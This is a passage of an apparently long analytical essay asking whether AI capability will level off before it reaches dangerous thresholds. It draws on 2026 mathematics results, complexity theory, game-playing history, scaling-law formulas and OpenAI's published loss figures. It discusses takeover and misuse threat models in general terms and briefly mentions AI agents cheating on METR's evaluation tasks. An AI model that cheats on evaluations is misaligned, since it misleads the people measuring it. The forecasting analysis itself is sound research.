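In October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Humans had solved none of these problems, so an AI limited to existing human knowledge would have solved none either.

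The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also relied heavily on existing work. Leo Torres's newsletter issue *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) relays a number theorist's comment that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

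This is a fair correction to the idea that somebody typed in the question and got a proof, but it doesn't save the argument for a ceiling. According to the same newsletter, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science, credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. The need for an expert partner also provides little safety, since a hostile expert could work with an AI system for months too.

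A better reason for caution is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Even if Yudkowsky is right, a ceiling could remain for work that is slow or hard to test, such as much of laboratory biology.

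This narrower ceiling probably would not keep anyone safe. Computers can test cyberattacks. Biology is harder to test, but guiding an untrained person through making a known pathogen takes knowledge that human experts already have. A ceiling at expert level would therefore lie at or above the level needed to give that guidance.

### Problems that intelligence may not solve

Other arguments place the limit in the world rather than in the models. On this view, many problems get harder faster than any thinker can get better, so the power of intelligence will level off, much as bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food.

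Some people argue from this that AI is intrinsically safe. A lead over rivals gives a developer less advantage as capabilities approach a ceiling. On the logistic curve from the first table, which has a ceiling of 500, a developer one year ahead of a rival is at first about 10% more capable. That advantage falls to roughly 3% by year 20 and 0.3% by year 40. According to this argument, the world would end up with many AI systems of similar ability. None could overpower the rest, so they would have to trade and cooperate with one another and with people.

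The argument gives a reason to worry less about a single system taking over. It is much less reassuring about misuse, since a world with many equally capable systems also has many people who could use one to make a weapon. It also rests on the assumption that defences can handle the level of ability these systems share, which proponents of the ceiling hypothesis have to show.

Chaos is probably the clearest example of a limit that intelligence can't remove. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the initial measurements extends a useful forecast by less than a week. But few catastrophic acts depend on long forecasts; someone who releases a pathogen, for example, doesn't need to predict who will catch it.

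Computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires, produced evidence for both sides in 2026. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a logical formula that has n variables and is built from clauses of three variables each. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Trying all combinations takes 2^n attempts, which for 300 variables is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Since that exponent grows more slowly than n, the hypothesis is false.

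Beliefs about what is hard rested partly on people's failure to do it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft on why researchers thought several well-known problems had no faster algorithms. For each problem, the first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which Gasarch called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

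In practice, however, the refutation changes nothing. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the methods that working 3-SAT solvers use. The larger question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open. Fortnow still thinks that settling it requires techniques AI won't come up with on its own, but admits in the same post to having given up predicting what AI will prove next.

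AI has also reached a limit that it proved itself. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, the main operation inside a neural network, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Google DeepMind got the exponent below 2.37117 in August, and that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November, only about three months after the August record, OpenAI proved that any circuit built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The exponent therefore can't fall any further for circuits of this kind, though a different kind might do better.

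Limits like these are poor protection because they concern the hardest cases. A problem can be intractable in general even if most of the examples people care about are easy. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in one program, not a method that works on every program. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that would need P to equal NP.

Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things out in the real world, which limits how fast it can be gained. They also argue that people with good tools are already close to the achievable limit on many tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their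 own interests.

Even if both predictions hold, a cyberattack requires neither skill, and experiments on software take seconds. Inventing a new pathogen would take slow laboratory work, so a limit of this kind seems most plausible there. But a two-year experiment only delays a discovery by two years. The argument supports the claim that AI will transform medicine or the economy gradually much better than it supports the claim that AI's capability will stop growing.

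### What language models may lack

Some researchers think language models lack something essential, and most often they name continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, compares current models to a driver who has to start again from the first lesson to learn parallel parking. Developers train a model on all its data before release. To teach it something lasting afterwards, they have to retrain it on the old material plus the new.

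In late 2025, AI companies were paying for large numbers of artificial training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives this as a reason to be sceptical of short timelines, since the work would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job as people do.

The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that written notes and long contexts may be an adequate substitute for continual learning. A model can save notes from one session and read them in the next, and newer models do this better. Notes can also distract a model. The post describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that the approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

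Reading notes is probably a poor substitute for learning an unfamiliar field gradually, as a person does. But some dangerous tasks may not require that kind of learning, and regular retraining gives successive models a slow version of it. The work on the Riemann hypothesis lasted for months, and a human expert, Alpöge, was involved throughout. He may have supplied some of the continuity that the models lacked.

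Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that large language models will level off before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. Byrnes's 2023 *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* calls people with this view "LLM plateau-ists". Some of them think the models aren't built in the right way, while others expect data or computing power to run out first. Byrnes belongs mainly to the first group but keeps most of the reasoning private, because if it is correct, publishing it could help someone build the more dangerous kind of AI. As a result, outsiders can't check the argument properly.

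In June 2026, Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Chess programs keep improving, and each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but they are never going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess program would level off at 50% no matter how good its chess became.

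This revised view is much easier to reconcile with the 2026 results in mathematics than a general plateau is. It is also less comforting, because Byrnes is talking about one of the highest thresholds for danger and the ceiling hypothesis is about the lowest. A language model could become skilled enough at mathematics and programming to pass the threshold for cyberattacks while still lacking whatever a takeover of the world requires.

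Byrnes also insists that a limit on language models would not make AI safe, because someone will eventually build another kind of AI without that limit, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. He would even be slightly less worried if language models were enough for transformative AI. He suspects that, with better algorithms, the computing power that went into GPT-4 in 2023 would be plenty for this other kind of AI. If so, the data centres that companies have built for language models could run it from the start, and its capability could rise very quickly.

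"Language models never cross D" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AI never crosses D", and most prominent sceptics defend only the weaker one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Both objections are about how to build more capable AI. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

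### Why upper limits have been hard to state

In an essay written a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini asks what a convincing limit on language models would look like. Taller towers get you closer to the Moon, and a hot-air balloon gets you closer still, but physics explains why neither will ever get you there. Nobody has an equivalent law for language models. People have instead predicted particular things that the models would never do, and Carlini lists four of these predictions. By March 2025 he considered the first three at least partly wrong.

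| Supposed limit | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Models can't learn from a handful of examples | OpenAI's o3 solved abstract puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense |
| Models can't do better than their training data | Models that learned chess from weak players surpassed those players' games |
| Models can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead | Models can write out intermediate steps before answering |
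| Models can't produce new knowledge | AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems |

The third of these was a real mathematical constraint on models that answer immediately. A network with 100 layers can perform only about 100 operations in sequence for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Developers got around this limit by letting the model write out its reasoning before answering. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so 10,000 tokens allow up to a million operations in sequence.

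Carlini thought that the fourth might be a barrier the models would never cross, but noted that it is hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. The 2026 proofs may well do that too. But even if the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can only recombine what humans know, that limit can't place the ceiling very low.

None of this rules out a limit. Carlini still believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way, but had "no earthly idea" what. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and Carlini thought that progress might plateau over the next five years, but also that AI might outperform experts at most work within three to five years. Carlini suggested that anyone who believes in a limit should name in advance a specific task that language models will never do. For the ceiling hypothesis,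 the most useful task to name would be one that is necessary for catastrophic harm, but the arguments above don't identify one.

There is little reason to expect AI capability to stop at the human level. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that human brains are subject to constraints that computers don't share. The birth canal restricted the size of the brain, because it can't widen much without making it difficult to walk. Developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

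These comparisons apply better to AI in general than to language models, which inherit some human limitations from their training text. Even so, if their ceiling coincided with ours, that would need explaining.

### How AI passed through the human range in games

Games provide the longest record of AI rising from weak play to championship level. Chess programs could play complete games at roughly a beginner's level by the late 1950s, and about 40 years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, the same progress took about 30 years, from the weak programs of the 1980s to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016.

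The last part of AI's progress toward a capability can be much quicker. MIRI notes that in about a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and far surpassed every human player within three days.

Chess programs spent 40 years within the human range, so slow progress through that range would not be unusual for AI. That slow progress could have been mistaken for a ceiling, but chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the human champions, and nothing unusual happened at human level.

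StarCraft II, a fast-moving strategy game, is probably the closest precedent for AI stalling just below the best human level. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players but did not clearly surpass the very best. Work stopped there because DeepMind moved on to other problems, so the case gives little evidence about how far the method could have gone.

Draughts (checkers) is a better precedent for a ceiling near human level, because the greatest human player, Marion Tinsley, played almost perfectly. He lost only a handful of games in about four decades. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect machine could not have beaten Tinsley unless he made a mistake.

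How far AI could surpass human ability depends on the task, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Go leaves a great deal of room above the best human players, while draughts leaves almost none. Finding flaws in the world's software seems much more like Go, because the programs are far too large for anyone to examine completely. But games give AI an advantage that most work does not, because a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won.

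### Technologies that levelled off

Many technologies have followed S-curves, but when one curve flattens, another often takes over. Carlini gives the example of computers. Physics ruled out packing a million vacuum tubes into a square inch. Anyone who predicted a limit on that basis was right about vacuum tubes, but engineers switched to transistors, and computers went on improving for decades.

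Aircraft speed followed the same pattern for a while. A German propeller plane reached 755 km/h in 1939, and propeller planes got only slightly faster after that, because propellers lose efficiency as their blades approach the speed of sound. Jets avoided the problem, and in 1976 an American SR-71 set a record of about 3,530 km/h. A forecaster in 1939 who correctly predicted the ceiling for propeller planes could still have underestimated the ceiling for aircraft by a factor of nearly five. Byrnes holds essentially this view of AI, with language models in the place of propeller planes.

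But then aircraft did stop getting faster. The 1976 record for a crewed jet has lasted for 50 years, and airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Faster flight was possible, as rocket planes had already shown, but it was too expensive and noisy for most purposes, and it overheated the aircraft.

The American Moon programme stopped even more abruptly. Carlini recounts that NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, but its share of the budget then halved within about five years and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has done so since. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have predicted that people would reach Mars long before now.

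Progress in language models could stall in a similar way, since it has also depended on rapidly growing budgets. A limit on spending is a more plausible reason for them to level off than a law of intelligence, although research and programming skills are much easier to sell than trips to the Moon. A ceiling set by cost can also rise if the technology gets cheaper or a government decides the result is worth paying for.

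These precedents support the ceiling hypothesis least on the question of danger, because aircraft and rockets levelled off only after they could kill millions of people. Aircraft had destroyed whole cities by 1945, three decades before their speed record stopped rising. The United States and the Soviet Union had rockets that could carry nuclear warheads between continents about ten years before the first Moon landing.

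## Training experiments and the limits in scaling laws

Researchers have also looked for limits by training language models under controlled conditions. The formulas that best fit the results include a literal asymptote.

### The floor in the loss formula

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The standard measure of its error is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10%, 0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a text it hasn't seen.

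A scaling-law experiment measures how a model's loss depends on its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of tokens of text it is trained on. Researchers train many fairly small models, varying both numbers, and fit a formula to the final losses. The formula then predicts the loss of a much larger model before anyone trains it.

The best-known example is from Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their formula was

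L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (not the danger threshold, for once). The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss that comes from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. No model could work out a stranger's phone number from the words before it.

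DeepMind used these experiments to choose the size of a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, the sum of the constant 1.69, a model-size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16. Halving the model-size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computing power and lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. Another 90-fold increase lowers it to 1.75.

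The loss approaches a floor with steeply diminishing returns, which understandably leads people to expect language models to level off, but the position of that floor is quite uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from a graph and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their fit puts the floor, E, at 1.82. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor under the original constants, but only 0.16 under the new ones.

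The formula also describes one way of training on one kind of text, and better methods change the constants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is at most about 170 times as many as Chinchilla took. Under DeepMind's 2022 formula, an increase of that size would remove only a little over half of the reducible loss. Most of the difference between Chinchilla and the Claude models of 2026 must therefore have come from something other than scaling up as the 2022 formula describes.

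Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much better data and better model designs had each improved pretraining. They trained small models on combinations of the publicly known model design and the best-known public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The models had learned from different text, so their losses couldn't be compared fairly, and Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, 10^19 operations, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

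These models were very small, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb some bad data. They also point out that new designs were probably valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a small experiment can't capture.

Their result suggests one way pretraining could stall. If the gains come mostly from data, and AI-written text turns out to be a poor substitute for human text, then filtering the same internet more carefully can bring only limited gains. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to expect this. They didn't test AI-written training text, so their experiment leaves the question open.

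### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

The irreducible loss is the error that would remain if a model predicted every text as well as the preceding words allow. Predicting a text that well can take more skill than writing it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the biologist. So if this minimum loss did correspond to a limit on capability, that limit would probably be far above the level of human experts, and above D as well.

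In practice a model could get close to the floor without being that good, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them require much thought. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a technical argument is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That change is too small to notice on a loss curve, so a curve that looks flat can hide large gains in the skills that matter for danger.

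Loss is still informative. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues studied models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters at many points during training. They found that a model's loss predicted its behaviour better than its size or the computing power spent on it. So among models that have only been pretrained, a lower loss usually means a better model. But nobody has a table that converts a given loss into a specific ability, such as taking over a company's network.

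Small improvements also matter a lot on long tasks, as the earlier table of 1,000-task jobs illustrated. Assume again that a single error ruins the job. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At an accuracy of 0.99, the length n is about 69 steps, and at 0.999 it is about 693. When errors are rare, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

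The formula also implies that models would hit a true ceiling only if their error rate stopped falling. If they could never get below one error in a thousand steps, they would be limited to about 693 steps. Even then, a model that noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its errors would manage ten times as many.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models can carry out a long plan, so the experiment removed the need for knowledge or planning. Each model got a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn it received new words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. A test of single turns would therefore have shown little benefit from the extra size.

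Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because errors led to more errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes of their own. This effect largely went away in models that reasoned before they answered, which weakens the case that it puts a ceiling on long tasks. The best of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 432.

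Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and the assumption that one error ruins everything is too strict for most real work, where people fix their mistakes. The formula therefore can't reliably forecast how long a cyberattack a model can carry out. But it does show that the diminishing returns often seen on short tests are compatible with growing returns on long ones.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

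Reinforcement learning experiments have produced scaling curves with an explicit ceiling on performance instead of a floor on error. Of the experimental results so far, these curves are the closest to what the ceiling hypothesis describes.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of the training compute C:

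R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before this training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 45% at C_mid, 57% with ten times as much compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. Someone who saw the third result would have good reason to say that the method had stopped producing large gains.

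The curves predicted results well. For the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. Such predictions can help a company decide whether to continue a run, and they are better evidence of a real asymptote than most benchmarks provide.

But the ceiling depended on the training method. In the most striking case, using more digits for the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The extra precision helped because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches disturb training. A researcher who hadn't found the problem could easily have mistaken 52% for a limit on what the model could learn.

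Changing the loss function, using a larger model or larger batches of problems, and letting the model reason for longer also moved the ceiling. Longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. The order of the problems and the way of averaging and normalising rewards mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so a small experiment that only compares results after a few hours can pick the wrong method.

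A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve fitted to it must have a ceiling, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. The curves also cover only one set of mathematics problems, and harder problems would give different curves. They support the conclusion that a fixed method, applied to a fixed kind of problem, levels off. The ceiling hypothesis depends on the much stronger claim that developers will run out of better methods and more useful problems before their models become dangerous.

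Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, pretraining limits what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models different numbers of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models, which had only been pretrained, when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when each had hundreds.

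For example, a base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that 2% to 60% while lowering the model's success rate on another problem from 2% to almost zero. The model then does much better on first attempts but solves fewer problems when given many attempts.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a wider range of problems that included logic puzzles and programming. On some puzzles the starting model failed every attempt, while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. This suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues found is partly a result of short training on familiar kinds of mathematics. It doesn't quite settle the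 matter, because a model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success.

In assessing the ceiling hypothesis, I think it is a mistake to read this dispute as a choice between a low ceiling and no ceiling.

A base model that gets each step of a 100-step job right 90% of the time completes the job about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the model completes the job 90% of the time. Yue and colleagues would say that the base model already had the ability, but the trained model would be considerably more useful to an attacker. A base model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can produce any text. Saying that a trained model can do "nothing that the base model couldn't produce" therefore puts almost no limit on what the trained model can do.

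### OpenAI's loss figures

Most of these experiments used small models, because AI companies usually keep the losses of their best models secret. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most modern AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki wants developers to use log-perplexity when they agree on shared safety standards.

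GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raising e to the power of these numbers shows that GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model between 2.1. The figures are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

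METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of models that OpenAI has released, leaving out a more recent internal model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

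A loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches its floor, but this one fell faster. Raschka reads the chart as evidence that pretraining isn't levelling off, which seems right for 2026. But the loss can't keep falling at the recent rate for long. At 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and the irreducible loss of real code must be above zero. So the loss must eventually flatten, but that alone will be weak evidence about capability.

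It is also hard to tell how impressive the fall was without knowing the floor, which OpenAI's published figures don't include. As a rough guess, if DeepMind's 2022 exponents also apply to this code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with a floor of zero would be equivalent to using about 3 times as much training compute. With a floor of 0.5 it would be equivalent to about 19 times as much, and with a floor of 0.6 about 75 times.

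Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or around three years at the old rate.

### Why the loss fell faster

One possible explanation is that AI had begun to speed up research at OpenAI. That would be a sign of the feedback loop that the fast-takeoff view depends on.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it produced a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its backlog of ideas and its unused computing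 power in quick succession. The timing fits, since about five or six months seem to separate Spud from the next big model, and outside estimates put a large training run at three to four months.

If gw is right, it makes more sense to average over both the slow and fast periods. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a fall of about 0.16, or 0.06 a year. This is almost three times the old rate but less than half the recent one. At that pace, the loss would reach Pachocki's window in 12 to 16 months.

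The earlier part of the chart fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. All the figures come from a single set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the set is small. Ord is concerned that this produced the bend, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. Raschka mentions in passing that developers are still working out how much code to include in the training mix. If OpenAI increased the share of code in 2026, its models would have improved at predicting code, but not necessarily anything else.

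Another concern, which Mowshowitz passes on, is that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens, for example, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

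On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki by publishing the loss curve of the Claude models. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Anthropic's curve roughly fits the catch-up explanation, which predicts a smaller acceleration at a company that never stopped improving its pretraining, but the explanation still has to account for some acceleration there.

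### Similar losses, very different models

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table shows how much loss leaves out. Faisal reports the scores, which are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
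|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Most of this gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o but is still well behind o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

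Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to put a lower bound on its capability, but not an upper one. This is a serious problem for inferring a capability ceiling from pretraining. Someone who saw only OpenAI's losses between 2023 and late 2025 would have concluded that its models had plateaued, even though in that time they went from struggling with competition mathematics to being very good at it.

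The reverse puzzle appeared in 2026, when the loss fell much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break in its trend. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which the loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens together, for instance in a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of many tokens until the end of 2025, and more from better single-token prediction since then. If so, overall capability could have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed.

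METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its reports. If it is correct, language models have already gone through one plateau of the kind the ceiling hypothesis predicts, but in only one of the two skills. A plateau would suggest a ceiling on capability only if both skills leveled off at the same time, and OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show that at least one of them is still improving.

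## Curve fits to measured capability over time

Pretraining loss only loosely predicts what a finished model can do, so many forecasters fit their curves to test results instead. They argue most about METR's plot of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It also suits the question of a ceiling better than most tests do, because a time horizon, unlike a percentage score, can keep growing. A plateau would therefore be some evidence that capability had levelled off.

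### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task.
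2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR checks for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a scale where equal steps are equal multiples. If the points lie on a straight line, growth is exponential.

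The curve in step 3 is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. This is also an S-curve, but it describes one model on tasks of different lengths, so its shape is not evidence about whether capability levels off over time.

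In this example the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real models' success rates can fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which makes the gap between the two horizons wider. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes.

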